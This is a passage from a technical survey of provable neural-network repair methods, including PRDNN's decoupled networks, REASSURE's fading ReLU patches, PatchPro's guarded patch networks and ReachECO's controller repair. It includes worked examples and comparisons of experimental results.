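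*A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019), an earlier paper by Sotoudeh and Thakur, describes how to do the splitting in two dimensions. The algorithm stores each piece as a list of corners in order around its edge and processes the network layer by layer. If a neuron's sum is positive at one corner and negative at another, the neuron switches somewhere inside the piece. The algorithm finds the points on two edges where the sum is zero and cuts the piece along the line between them. For example, if the sum is 2 at one end of an edge and −1 at the other, the cut starts two-thirds of the way from the first end. The cutting continues until no neuron switches inside any piece. The paper then used a greedy solver to search for weights that met as many of the constraints as possible, which the linear program later replaced.

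Suppose the one-input network must output a value between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The border at x = 1 divides this interval into two pieces. PRDNN therefore constrains the output at four endpoints: 0.5 and 1 for the left piece, and 1 and 1.5 for the right piece. The smallest repair lowers the first neuron's input weight by 0.2. The repaired network's output falls from −0.4 at x = 0.5 to −0.8 at x = 1, then rises to −0.7 at x = 1.5.

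The point x = 1 has to appear twice because the two pieces can give different outputs there after a repair. PRDNN computes each copy with the on/off states from inside its own piece, so the guarantee holds whichever side the network assigns the border point to. In this example both pieces give the same output there, because the repair did not change the second neuron.

### Where the repaired function jumps

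The two-point repair leaves an upward jump of 1.133 in the output at the border x = 1. Between 0 and 1, the repaired network computes −1.6x, which approaches −1.6 as x approaches 1. Just above 1, it computes −1.6x + 2.133x − 1 = 0.533x − 1, which starts at about −0.467.

In an ordinary ReLU network, a neuron switches on where its sum is zero, so its contribution starts from zero and the graph bends without a gap. In the decoupled network, the activation channel still switches the second neuron on at x = 1, but that neuron's value sum there is now 2.133 − 1 = 1.133, all of which enters the output at once. The jump equals the repair's change to the neuron's sum at the border, so a small edit leaves a small jump. In a deep network, editing an early value layer also changes the sums of later neurons, and the output may jump at any of their borders.

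One could constrain the second neuron's value sum to be zero at x = 1, which means c + d = 0. The smallest repair then has a = 0.6, c = 3.4 and d = −3.4, for a total change of 7.4 instead of 1.73. This repair produces the same function as the repair of the output weights. With more inputs, the condition is stricter, because a neuron in the first hidden layer switches along a whole line or plane and its value sum has to be zero everywhere on it. In general, this is possible only if the new weights and bias are a multiple of the old ones. The edit would then only rescale the neuron, which a change to its outgoing weights could do without a second channel.

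### What a jump means for control and robustness

In *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics* (2023), Majd, Clark and colleagues argue that the discontinuity makes decoupled networks unusable for robot control. They repaired a network that sets the ankle angle of a powered lower-leg prosthesis. Their specification limits how much the angle can change from one time step to the next, so that the ankle does not move faster than the device or its wearer can follow. If the sensor readings cross a border where the output jumps by more than this limit, the controller breaks the specification, however little the readings changed. Noise near the border could also make the commanded angle switch back and forth.

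Majd and colleagues instead edit a single layer of an ordinary network, which keeps the output continuous. Their solver must then search over the neurons' on/off states. Their largest repair, on a network with 256 neurons in each hidden layer, took up to ten hours.

Their conclusion is too broad for controllers that choose from a fixed set of actions. Kresse and colleagues study controllers that divide the input space into cells and assign one constant action to each, so the output jumps at many of the cell borders by design. Their verifier splits every set of possible states along those borders and tracks each part under its own action. With it, they repaired controllers and proved them safe in three simulated control tasks. ACAS Xu also chooses from a fixed set, picking the lowest-scoring of five advisories, so its advice changes abruptly even when its scores are continuous. A jump in the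 scores affects the advice only if it changes which score is lowest.

Robustness claims are more likely to fail after such a repair. Many of them rely on a bound of the form "the output changes by at most L times the change in the input". The original one-input network satisfies this with L = 1 for positive inputs. After the two-point repair, the inputs 0.999 and 1.001 give outputs of about −1.598 and −0.466, so the output changes by more than 500 times the change in the input. This ratio grows without limit as the two inputs move closer together, so no finite L satisfies the bound.

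Checking the slopes would miss this, because the repaired function's slopes on either side of the border are only −1.6 and 0.533. Fu's search for steep linear regions therefore works only for continuous functions.

A region specification can still require the same label throughout a small neighbourhood of an input, and PRDNN can guarantee it there. Outside that neighbourhood, any bound that depended on continuity is no longer guaranteed after the repair.

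### Repairing an image classifier on difficult photographs

Sotoudeh and Thakur's first experiment was a point repair of SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 18 layers and 727,626 parameters. They kept only nine of its labels, and it correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary ImageNet photographs with those labels. The repair set came from the natural adversarial images, a collection of difficult photographs that Tao and colleagues later used to test APRNN. The network correctly classified 18.6% of the 752 images in the collection that had these nine labels.

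The researchers tried to repair each of ten layers separately. They measured drawdown on about 500 ordinary photographs and compared the results with those from fine-tuning the whole network under two settings.

| Images in repair set | Layers repaired | Drawdown, best layer (points) | Drawdown, worst layer (points) | Time, best layer | Drawdown, fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 of 10 | 3.6 | 39.0 | 1 min 39 s | 8.2 and 10.2 |
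| 200 | 10 of 10 | 1.1 | 40.8 | 2 min 51 s | 9.6 and 9.6 |
| 400 | 10 of 10 | 5.1 | 51.4 | 4 min 45 s | 11.1 and 13.8 |
| 752 | 7 of 10 | 5.3 | 58.8 | 8 min 28 s | 13.4 and 15.4 |

For all 752 images, the solver proved that two of the layers had no repair and ran out of time on a third. Every other attempt succeeded, but repairs of early layers could remove more than half of the network's accuracy, while repairs of later layers consistently did less damage. Each repair was the smallest possible for its layer, so even a minimal weight change can greatly reduce accuracy elsewhere.

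Fine-tuning also corrected every image in the repair set, so PRDNN's advantage here was in drawdown. The comparison somewhat favors PRDNN, because the researchers picked the best layer using the same photographs they used to report its drawdown. There were only about 500 of these photographs, so one percentage point of drawdown is about five images. The researchers did not measure generalization, because the difficult images share no feature that a repair could carry over to new ones.

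### Repairing a digit classifier along lines of fog

The second experiment required correct labels along whole lines from clean handwritten digits to their foggy versions. The classifier had three layers and about 90,000 parameters. It correctly labeled 96.5% of clean test digits but only 19.5% of 10,000 foggy ones.

Splitting 100 lines along the linear regions produced 16,024 corner points, or about 80 pieces per line. The researchers repaired the second and third layers but not the first, because its connections to all 784 pixels would have given the linear program too many unknowns. For fine-tuning, they sampled the same number of points at random from the lines.

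| Method, 100 lines | Drawdown (points) | Generalization (points) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN, layer 2 | 2.4 | 42.9 | 10 min 56 s |
| PRDNN, layer 3 | 5.9 | 46.0 | 18.4 s |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 3.2 | 60.0 | 1.6 s |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 31.4 | 37.7 | 3.1 s |

Fine-tuning with the lower learning rate generalized better than either provable repair and took under two seconds. PRDNN generalized better than both fine-tuning settings only with the smallest repair set, of 10 lines. With 50 lines, fine-tuning at the higher learning rate did not converge, and after 1,000 passes over the data the network had lost 85 percentage points of accuracy on clean digits. PRDNN does not require choosing a learning rate, and it is the only method of the two that guarantees the label along the entire line.

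Almost all of the 11 minutes for the second layer went to the linear program itself. Finding the linear regions took one second.

### Repairing slices of ACAS Xu

The third experiment repaired N2,9 on the ten two-dimensional slices through the input region of property φ8. Splitting the slices produced more than 150,000 corner points. The repair took 21.2 seconds, including 7 seconds to solve the linear program.

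The repaired network met the specification at every point of all ten slices and handled all 5,466 inputs in the drawdown set correctly. It also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 further violations of φ8 from other slices, but still violated φ8 on the remaining 290. Fine-tuning generalized slightly better but introduced hundreds of new errors.

Only the last layer could be repaired. For every other layer, the linear program had no solution, which proves that no edit of that value layer alone could meet the specification. This weakens the experiment as evidence for decoupling. No ReLU follows the last layer of N2,9, so editing its value weights leaves the hidden neurons the same in both channels. The repaired network is equivalent to an ordinary network with new output weights and has no jumps. The repair relied on the linear program and the reduction to corners, both of which would have been available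 without a second channel. The repairs of SqueezeNet's inner layers and of the digit classifier's second layer are better tests of the design.

### Later work

*SyReNN* (2021), which presents Sotoudeh and Thakur's tool for finding linear regions, includes a case study that uses the same reduction to corners. After a plot of an ACAS Xu network's advice showed an asymmetrical border between "strong left" and "strong right", the researchers patched the network to meet several specifications.

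Most later repair tools use ordinary networks again. Thakur later worked on APRNN, PREPARED and ProGrad, which all edit the existing weights. Tao and colleagues rebuilt PRDNN to run on graphics processors, but their version ran out of memory on ResNet152 and VGG19. Other researchers use PRDNN mainly as a baseline. In *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), for instance, it repaired every robustness violation it was given, but with a large drawdown.

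Researchers are still working on the problem that decoupling addressed, how to repair a layer followed by an activation function. *WARP* (2026) addresses it for transformers that classify text. A classifier with two labels has few weights in its last layer, so as corrections are added, soon no edit to that layer can satisfy them all. *WARP* therefore edits the layer before it, which has many more weights. It keeps a single set of weights, updates them over several rounds, and bases its guarantee on the final margins by which the correct labels win.

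Sotoudeh and Thakur proposed converting a repaired network back into an ordinary one. An exact conversion is impossible when the repair has left a jump because, as Fu and Li point out, ReLU networks can represent only continuous functions. For a point repair, however, the conversion only has to preserve the outputs at the listed points. In the one-input example, the ordinary network −1.6·max(0, x) + 4.4·max(0, x − 1) gives the same outputs as the decoupled repair at 0.5 and 1.5 and has no jump.

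*Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) uses a similar conversion in training. The method first trains a network whose gates are fixed in advance, which makes the training problem convex, so a solver can find the best solution. A second step, which can be a linear program, turns the result into an ordinary ReLU network that fits the training data equally well. The method covers networks with one hidden layer. Adapting it to repair would also require a way to control the outputs between the listed points, where the original and converted networks can differ.

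## Adding a ReLU patch that fades out around the faulty region

Fu and Li's tool, REASSURE, leaves the original network's weights unchanged. It builds a second network for the linear region that contains a faulty input, and adds that network's output to the original output. This correction applies throughout the region and fades to zero a short distance outside it. Both networks use only ReLUs, so their sum is an ordinary ReLU network, and unlike a decoupled network, it has no jumps in its output.

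Fu and Li's running example is the network introduced earlier, with two inputs between 0 and 1:

y = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + max(0, 2x₁ − x₂).

At (0.9, 0.9) both neurons are on and the output is 2.6. Suppose that outputs above 2 are faulty.

### From a faulty input to its linear region

REASSURE repairs the whole linear region around the faulty input, so it must first describe that region with inequalities. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) shows how to get one inequality from each hidden neuron. The method runs the network on the faulty input and records the neuron's sum and its gradient with respect to the inputs. Until some neuron switches, the sum changes at exactly the rate given by the gradient, so a linear formula gives where the sum reaches zero.

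The first neuron's sum at (0.9, 0.9) is 1.7 and its gradient is (1, 2). It stays on as long as

1.7 + (x₁ − 0.9) + 2(x₂ − 0.9) ≥ 0,

which simplifies to x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 1. The second neuron has a sum of 0.9 and a gradient of (2, −1), which gives 2x₁ ≥ x₂. These match the earlier description of the region with corners (1, 0), (1, 1), (0.5, 1) and (0.2, 0.4). In a deeper network, a later neuron's gradient depends on which earlier neurons are on, and backpropagation computes it as usual.

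Dividing each neuron's sum by the length of its gradient gives the distance to its border, about 0.76 for the first and 0.40 for the second. Lee and colleagues trained networks to increase such distances, pushing the borders away from the data. This training should also help this kind of repair, since one patch would then cover more of the inputs around the faulty one.

### The smallest affine correction

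Inside the region, the network computes 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. REASSURE looks for an affine correction p(x) = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + d that makes the output 2 or less everywhere in the region. Among all such corrections, it selects the one whose largest absolute value in the region is smallest.

The corrected output is affine too, so checking the corners is enough. The original outputs at the corners are 2, 3, 1.5 and 0. The corner (1, 1) needs a correction of −1 or lower, so no solution can have a maximum absolute value below 1. Fu and Li use p(x) = −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which reaches −1 at (1, 1) and has a smaller absolute value everywhere else in the region. A constant correction of −1 would score equally well, because the objective depends only on the maximum absolute value.

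The earlier specification for this network also had a lower limit of 0, which this correction would violate by changing the output at (0.2, 0.4) from 0 to −0.3. With both limits in the linear program, 0.25 − 1.25x₁ is a solution, again with a largest value of 1. For a single region, the program has a solution as long as some output meets the constraints, because p can cancel the network's affine function and add a constant that meets them.

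A region of image inputs can have far too many corners to list, so the program uses LP duality to work from the region's inequalities instead. Any linear inequality that holds throughout a polytope follows from a sum of the polytope's own inequalities, each multiplied by a nonnegative number. With Fu and Li's correction, the requirement becomes 2.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≤ 3. Adding 2.5 times x₁ ≤ 1 to 0.5 times x₂ ≤ 1 gives exactly this inequality, which proves that the requirement holds throughout the region without checking any corners.

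While the correction is still unknown, the multipliers are unknown as well. Let λ₁ to λ₄ be the multipliers for x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1, −x₁ − 2x₂ ≤ −1 and −2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. The weighted sum has to match the requirement, so

λ₁ − λ₃ − 2λ₄ = 3 + c₁

λ₂ − 2λ₃ + λ₄ = 1 + c₂

λ₁ + λ₂ − λ₃ ≤ 3 − d.

These conditions are linear in all seven unknowns, so solving one LP can give both the correction and its proof. The limit on the size of p has the same form, with its own multipliers. Each requirement adds one multiplier per inequality, which means at most thousands of extra unknowns for a small network with 784-pixel images.

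### The support network

Adding p(x) to the output everywhere would repair the region but also change the function elsewhere. REASSURE therefore combines p(x) with a support network, which outputs 1 on the region and falls to 0 outside it.

Write s for the amount by which an input satisfies one of the inequalities, so that s is negative when the input violates it. For the second neuron, s = 2x₁ − x₂. Two ReLUs turn this into a ramp:

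r(s) = max(0, γs + 1) − max(0, γs).

The ramp equals 1 when the inequality holds. It falls linearly as the violation grows and reaches 0 when s = −1/γ, so a larger slope parameter γ makes the support fade faster. With γ = 10, the ramp is 0.6 for an input that violates the inequality by 0.04 and 0 for one that violates it by 0.1 or more.

An input belongs to the region only if it satisfies every inequality. For N inequalities, the support network computes

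g(x) = max(0, r(s₁) + … + r(s_N) − (N − 1)).

If all N ramps are at 1, their sum is N and g is 1. If one ramp falls to 0.6 and the others stay at 1, g is 0.6. If two fall to 0.6, g is 0.2, so the support fades faster beyond a corner than beyond a flat side. The limits on the inputs themselves don't need ramps, because no input lies beyond them. The example needs only two ramps, one for each neuron.

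The same γ can produce strips of different widths at different borders, because s measures the violation in the neuron's units. The width is 1/γ divided by the length of the neuron's gradient. Both gradients in the example have length √5, so with γ = 10 each strip is about 0.045 wide. A neuron with a gradient a tenth as long would have a strip ten times as wide.

### Combining the correction and the support

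The obvious way to combine the two is to multiply p(x) by g(x). But inside the strip both vary with the input, so their product would generally be curved, and a ReLU network can only compute functions made of flat pieces. REASSURE subtracts instead. The patch is

h(x) = max(0, p(x) − K(1 − g(x))) − max(0, −p(x) − K(1 − g(x))),

where K is a number at least as large as |p(x)| for every possible input. The first term handles positive corrections and the second handles negative ones. In both cases the formula shrinks the correction towards zero by K(1 − g), and stops at zero.

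On the region, g is 1, so the formula subtracts nothing and h equals p. Where g is 0, the formula subtracts K, which must be large enough to remove any correction completely. K therefore has to bound the size of the correction over the whole input domain, because an affine function keeps growing as its inputs move away from the region. For example, if x₂ could go up to 3, the correction at (1, 3) would be −2. With K = 1, the patch would still lower the output there by 1, even though g is 0.

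For inputs between 0 and 1, K = 1 is enough. With γ = 10, the repaired network behaves as follows.

| Input | Support g | Correction p | Applied correction h | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.9) | 1 | −0.90 | −0.90 | 2.60 | 1.70 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1 | −0.75 | −0.75 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| (0.42, 0.88) | 0.6 | −0.65 | −0.25 | 1.18 | 0.93 |
| (0.4, 0.9) | 0 | −0.65 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

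The faulty input now gives 1.7. The patch also halves the output for (0.5, 1), on the edge of the region, although that output was already acceptable. REASSURE confines the change to the region and its surroundings, but it is not designed to preserve correct outputs inside the region.

The third input lies just outside the region, because 2 × 0.42 is 0.04 less than 0.88. The formula subtracts 0.4 from a correction of size 0.65, leaving 0.25. As x₁ decreases from 0.42 with x₂ fixed at 0.88, the correction reaches zero at x₁ ≈ 0.408, before the support ends at x₁ = 0.39.

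In a strip beside a single border, K(1 − g) equals Kγ times the violation, so only the product of K and γ matters there. Doubling either K or γ would completely remove the correction at (0.42, 0.88). Overestimating K therefore doesn't harm locality, but it makes the patch steeper.

### Why the correction leaks

The change at (0.42, 0.88) is an unwanted side effect, since that input was outside the region and its output was fine. No choice of γ removes such changes completely, because ReLU networks can compute only continuous functions. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that they can compute every continuous function made of affine pieces. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) gives a direct construction for functions of one variable, with roughly one neuron for each bend in the graph.

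The patch leaks outside the region because it is continuous. If it were an affine function p inside the region and exactly 0 outside, p would have to be 0 along the whole border. A non-zero affine function of two inputs can be 0 along only one line, but this region has two borders at an angle to each other, so p would have to be 0 everywhere. Any useful correction of this form must therefore continue past at least one border.

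A patch that bends inside the region can sometimes avoid this. In the example, capping the output at 2 with one more ReLU would correct every faulty output and change nothing else, because the faulty inputs lie around (1, 1) and the output never exceeds 2 in the other regions. This works only because the specification is a simple limit on one output and the faulty inputs are away from the region's borders. When outputs are wrong up to a border, any continuous repair must also change outputs on the other side.

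A larger γ makes the leak narrower but steeper. Just outside the second neuron's border, the original function has a slope of √5, or about 2.2. The repaired function's slope there is about 22.6 with γ = 10 and about 224 with γ = 100. The rate at which a patched network's output changes always has a finite bound, whereas a decoupled network has no such bound if its output jumps. But the patched network's bound grows with γ, and for a controller whose output must not change too fast, a steep enough strip causes the same problem as a jump.

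*HiPreNets* (2025), a method for training very precise networks, can finish by adding a patch where one large error remains. The patch has two hidden layers of 16 neurons and is trained on inputs near the error, with more weight on those near its centre. The method multiplies the patch's output by an indicator that is 1 in the chosen neighbourhood and 0 elsewhere, so all other inputs keep exactly their old outputs. Nothing makes the patch equal zero at the edge of the neighbourhood, so the function generally jumps there.

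### Stitching patches for neighbouring regions

If the strips around two faulty regions don't meet, REASSURE can add one patch for each region. If the regions share a border, both supports equal 1 on it, so adding the patches would apply both corrections there.

In the neighbouring region, only the first neuron is on and the network computes x₁ + 2x₂ − 1, which has a maximum of 1.5 at (0.5, 1). If outputs there must not exceed 1.2, a constant correction of −0.3 is enough. The point (0.4, 0.8) lies on the border between the two regions and has an output of 1. The first region's correction there is −0.6 and the second's is −0.3. Either alone would be acceptable, but adding both patches lowers the output by 0.9, to 0.1.

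When the same correction works for several regions, the patch can apply it once, with the largest of their supports. *PRUNE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this to make a classifier "forget" training examples that their owners have withdrawn. It groups the withdrawn examples into clusters, computes a correction for each cluster's centre, and tests it on the cluster's other members. Each example the correction works for gets its own support network, and the patch uses the largest support. The examples it fails for go into the next round.

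When two regions need different corrections, REASSURE first applies p₁ to both, using the larger of their two supports. It then adds the difference p₂ − p₁ using only the second region's support, so the total correction in that region is p₂. At (0.4, 0.8), the first step subtracts 0.6 and the second adds 0.3, giving an output of 0.7. For a third region, REASSURE adds p₃ − p₂ using that region's support, and the earlier steps also include this support when taking the largest. Each step has its own K, which must be at least as large as the difference that step adds.

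The transition between two corrections still takes up some space. The last region in the order gets exactly its own correction, but the second step also changes the correction just inside the first region. At (0.41, 0.8), which is in the first region, the support of the second region is 0.8. K is 0.7 for this step, the largest possible difference between the corrections, so the total correction is about −0.44 instead of −0.605. The weaker correction does no harm here because the output is far below the limit of 2. It could matter where the first region needs its full correction right up to the border. Tao and colleagues argue that patches for adjacent regions can violate both specifications on their shared border.

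### Starting the patch from a hidden layer

In a large network, a region can have many inequalities, one for each hidden neuron, and each involves every input. For a digit classifier with 784 pixels and two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, a patch that starts from the pixels needs 200 inequalities in 784 variables. By Tao and colleagues' count, this patch has more parameters than the classifier.

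REASSURE can instead use the values in a hidden layer, called features, as the patch's inputs. It computes the features of the faulty input, finds the linear region of the remaining layers that contains them, and builds the correction and the support as before. If the patch starts after the first hidden layer of the digit classifier, it needs only 100 inequalities in 100 variables. The earlier layers can be of any kind, because the patch uses only their output.

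The patch is then local in feature space, which is weaker than being local among the inputs. In the two-input example, the inputs (0.4, 0.9) and (0.2, 1) both give hidden values of 1.2 and 0, so a patch computed only from the hidden values applies the same correction to both. This can help if inputs with similar features share the fault, since the patch may correct failures that nobody has found yet. It does harm if the features lack the information that separates inputs the network gets wrong from those it gets right.

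Starting the patch at a later layer also removes inequalities that limit where it acts. After the last hidden layer, the rest of the network is a single affine function, so its linear region is the whole feature space. The support is then 1 for every input, and the patch amounts to an edit of the output weights. Starting later therefore makes the patch smaller but less able to target the fault closely.

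Li and colleagues attach their patches this way, after an image classifier's feature extractor. Their correction pushes a withdrawn example towards a randomly chosen wrong label, so that its owner can check the result by querying the model. A model retrained without the example usually still classifies it correctly, so the forced error is more a visible sign of removal than an imitation of a model that never saw the data.

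When 100 to 500 examples were withdrawn, accuracy on them fell by about 90 to 98 percentage points. Test accuracy did not change for a classifier of handwritten digits, but for a classifier of small colour photographs it fell by 1 point with 100 withdrawn examples and 4 points with 500, so those patches also affected other inputs.

Shared features could explain this, and so could the bound in the patch formula. Li and colleagues set the bound to the correction's largest value on the regions they want to change. The correction can exceed this bound elsewhere in feature space, where the patch would stay partly active even with a support of 0. They also state as a theorem that a patch for one example leaves the outputs on all other training examples unchanged. That would require the bound to cover those examples too, and none of them could lie in the patched region or its strip.

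## Switching patches on with an explicit test of the input

REASSURE's correction extends past the border of the repaired region because a ReLU network can compute only continuous functions. Ordinary program code can also compute discontinuous ones, so it can check whether an input lies in the region and apply the correction only if it does. Every other input keeps exactly its old output. However, this hard guard makes the output jump at the region's border, and the repaired system becomes a network with a program running beside it rather than a single network.

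### Lookup tables and membership tests

The simplest repair of this kind stores the correct labels. Tao and colleagues built two versions as baselines for APRNN. For point repair, a hash table holds each listed input with its correct label. The program looks up every input and, if it finds a match, returns the stored label instead of the network's. For region repair, the program tests whether the input lies in a listed region and, if so, returns that region's label.

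If inequalities describe the region, the code only has to check that the input satisfies each one. Tao and colleagues describe regions by their corners, so their code solves a linear program instead. It looks for nonnegative weights that add up to 1 and make the weighted average of the corners equal to the input. Take the region with corners (1, 0), (1, 1), (0.5, 1) and (0.2, 0.4). The input (0.9, 0.9) is inside because it equals 0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.7 × (1, 1) + 0.2 × (0.5, 1). No such weights exist for (0.4, 0.9), so the system keeps the network's own output. Solving these linear programs for every new input slows the system down.

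Either baseline takes less than a second to set up, however large the network is. Coupling and linear regions don't matter. The three-point specification that PRDNN could not meet, and that APRNN could meet only by moving a border, would take three table entries. Two entries conflict only if they give different answers for the same input.

However, the table requires an exact match, so changing one pixel by one shade of grey brings back the old error. The membership test was almost as strict in Tao and colleagues' experiment, where each region had seven corners, all rotated versions of one foggy digit. Seven corners span at most six of the image space's 784 dimensions, so almost any noise moves an image out of the region. Neither baseline corrected any errors beyond its own list.

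A stored answer also works only where the same answer is right for the whole region. If the specification limits numerical scores that vary with the input, the program has to compute its output, which a small network can do.

### One small network per neighbourhood

PatchPro, which Chi, Ma and colleagues present in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, adds a patch network for each region. It mainly targets local robustness, meaning that a classifier gives the same label to every image that differs from a reference image by at most r in each pixel. These images form a box called the neighbourhood of the reference image. The guard compares a new input with each stored reference image, pixel by pixel. If no difference exceeds r, the program adds the output of that neighbourhood's patch to the original network's output.

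The patch has to make the network output the correct label for every input in the box. With 784 pixels, the box has too many corners to check, so PatchPro uses upper and lower bounds, as PREPARED does. PREPARED puts its bounds into a linear program, while PatchPro turns them into a training loss and adjusts the patch by gradient descent.

The bounds come from DeepPoly, a verification method. For each neuron, DeepPoly finds two affine functions of the previous layer's values, one that bounds the neuron's output from above and one that bounds it from below. Substituting these functions layer by layer back to the input gives an upper bound on how far each wrong label's score can exceed the right label's.

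Goldberger and colleagues' small network gives label 2 to the input (3, 4), where label 1 is correct. With r = 0.5, x₁ runs from 2.5 to 3.5 and x₂ from 3.5 to 4.5. Throughout this box, the first hidden neuron is off and the second is on, so y₂ − y₁ = 4x₁ − 2x₂. This difference is largest at (3.5, 3.5), where it equals 7, so the loss starts at 7. If the patch adds a constant c to y₁, the loss falls to 7 − c, and once c is slightly above 7, label 1 has the higher score everywhere in the box. With more labels, the loss is the sum of the positive bounds for all the wrong ones. The true difference between two scores never exceeds its bound, so a loss of zero means that no wrong label scores higher than the correct one for any input in the box.

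The bound was exact in this example because no neuron switched inside the box. When a neuron does switch, DeepPoly encloses its bent graph between straight lines, which leaves a gap. Suppose two neurons both compute max(0, x) for x between −1 and 1. Their difference is always 0, but DeepPoly's upper bound on it is 1. If the interval is split at x = 0, neither neuron switches inside either half, and the bound becomes 0.

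If the loss is still above zero after ten passes of training, PatchPro halves the boxes with the largest remaining loss, up to 800 of them. It cuts each box along the input where the box's width times the slope of the loss is largest. It then trains the same patch on all the smaller boxes. If 25 rounds of this don't succeed, PatchPro returns the network without a guarantee.

Where two neighbourhoods overlap, the program adds both patches, although PatchPro trains each patch alone with the original network. Overlaps should be rare for handwritten digits. Even with r = 0.3, two boxes overlap only if their reference images differ by at most 0.6 in every pixel, on a scale from 0 (blank) to 1 (full ink).

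### Patches at a hidden layer

Bounds become slow to compute and very loose in a deep image classifier. For such networks, PatchPro attaches the patch to the output of the penultimate layer and computes bounds from that layer onward, while the guard still compares pixels.

Training then requires the range of features that the neighbourhood can produce. PatchPro estimates this range by attacking the network inside the neighbourhood, recording the features of the attack images, and taking the smallest box containing them all. An image that the attacks missed may have features outside this box, so bounds computed on the box are not guaranteed to hold for the whole neighbourhood. Chi and colleagues acknowledge this, although they claim provable repair on multiple high-dimensional datasets in their abstract. The only image classifiers their proofs cover are those for handwritten digits.

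### Images outside every repaired neighbourhood

Most new images will lie outside every stored neighbourhood. For these, PatchPro adds the patches of all reference images whose label matches the original network's prediction. With 1,000 reference images spread evenly over ten labels, about 100 patches act at once.

Each of these patches was trained to give the same label the highest score inside its own box, so together they probably strengthen whatever the network already predicts. This makes a correct prediction less likely to change under a small disturbance, but it also reinforces a wrong one. PatchPro computes no bounds for these images, so its proof doesn't cover them.

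The rule also needs the undisturbed image x′, but a deployed classifier may receive only the attacked image. Chi and colleagues select the patches using x′ and then keep the same patches for every image within r of it, which they describe as setting up the defence before the attack. Applying the rule to the attacked image instead would select patches for the label that the attacker wanted, because the attack has already fooled the original network. Chi and colleagues suggest adding a separate detector that can usually recover the right label, but their experiments do not include one.

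The repaired neighbourhoods don't have this problem, because the guard stores their centres. But the guard could then return the stored label directly, as a lookup function does, and guarantee the same label throughout the box without any training. For plain classification, the patches are useful only if they improve the results elsewhere or if other software needs the scores.

### PatchPro's results

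Chi and colleagues repaired three classifiers of handwritten digits, two of small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, and two of larger photographs from Tiny ImageNet. The radius r was 0.05, 0.1 or 0.3 for digits, 4/255 or 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and 2/255 or 4/255 for Tiny ImageNet. For each repair, they attacked between 50 and 1,000 images and gave the tools the resulting adversarial examples. After the repair, they attacked the network again with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

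These are the results for a convolutional digit classifier with 200 adversarial examples and r = 0.1. TRADES is a form of adversarial training, which trains the whole network on attacked images.

| Tool | Listed examples corrected | Drawdown (points) | Repaired neighbourhoods that withstood new attacks | Test images that withstood attacks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN | 100% | 2.2 | 0% | 0% | 41 s |
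| APRNN | 100% | 0.3 | 0.5% | 9.2% | 179 s |
| REASSURE | 100% | 0.0 | 0% | 0% | 1,801 s |
| TRADES | 91.5% | 0.4 | 62.0% | 53.3% | 18 s |
| PatchPro | 100% | 0.0 | 100% | 98.2% | 75 s |

PRDNN, APRNN and REASSURE corrected every listed example but left almost every neighbourhood open to a new attack. They work with corners or single linear regions, neither of which can cover a box of 784-pixel images, so this comparison tests them beyond what they can guarantee. Some of APRNN's other results look unreliable. On the smaller fully connected classifier, its reported repair rate was often 0%, with drawdowns between 48 and 84 points, even though a linear program with no solution should return no network.

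PatchPro's 98.2% on test images depends on choosing the patches from the undisturbed image, so it doesn't measure protection against a real attacker. The results on photographs support this reading. The share of test images that withstood attacks equals each network's ordinary accuracy (93.4% for VGG19, 88.3% for ResNet18, 64.4% for WRN101-2 and 68.2% for ResNet152), so the patches seem to keep whatever label the network gave the undisturbed image.

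Two further tests suggest that successful repair depends mostly on selecting the right patch. When Chi and colleagues used a single patch for all the CIFAR-10 images, it corrected only 8 to 18% of the listed examples, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten labels. Most of their patches had one linear layer, and patches with three hidden layers of 200 neurons did no better. On ResNet18, the larger patches reduced the share of test images that withstood attacks to as little as 60%, probably because extra layers loosen the bounds.

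PatchPro took at most 22 minutes for 1,000 digits and 91 minutes for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On Tiny ImageNet, TRADES also corrected every listed example and protected at least 97% of the neighbourhoods, but its accuracy fell by 43 to 65 points.

ACAS Xu suits a hard guard better because each property defines its input region in advance, so the guard only has to compare five numbers with fixed limits. Chi and colleagues repaired 35 of these networks that violated property φ2, which covers a distant and much slower intruder. Each repair used one patch as large as the network and took 21 seconds on average. The repaired networks handled 5,000 further counterexamples correctly and gave the same advisory as before on all 5,000 other test inputs.

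ART, which trains the original weights with a similar loss, also corrected all the counterexamples but changed 5.2% of the other advisories. PRDNN changed 88.8% and REASSURE 85.1%. REASSURE's figure is surprising for a tool designed to keep its changes local, and Chi and colleagues don't explain it. Its transition strips can be wide where a neuron's gradient is small, so a large number of patches might together affect much of the input space.

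### Repairing a controller after a failed safety proof

Kresse and colleagues repaired their controllers with ReachECO, which uses hard guards where a bad decision may cause harm only several steps later. These controllers can be trained with gradient descent, but they run as digital circuits made of small lookup tables. The circuit compares each input with a series of thresholds that mark the borders of the controller's cells.

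The verifier starts from a set of initial states and computes, step by step, boxes that contain every state the system could reach. If a box at step 10 may lead to a collision, ReachECO looks for another action that keeps every state in the box safe for one more step. If there is none, the tool goes back to step 9 and looks for an action that leaves safe choices for two steps. It keeps moving back until it finds such an action or reaches the start.

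Different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so ReachECO keeps every safe option it finds. A constraint solver chooses one action per cell to satisfy every requirement, preferring small changes. The verifier then checks the new controller from the earliest step the repair affects. ReachECO also records states where it has shown that no available action avoids harm, so that it does not repeat searches.

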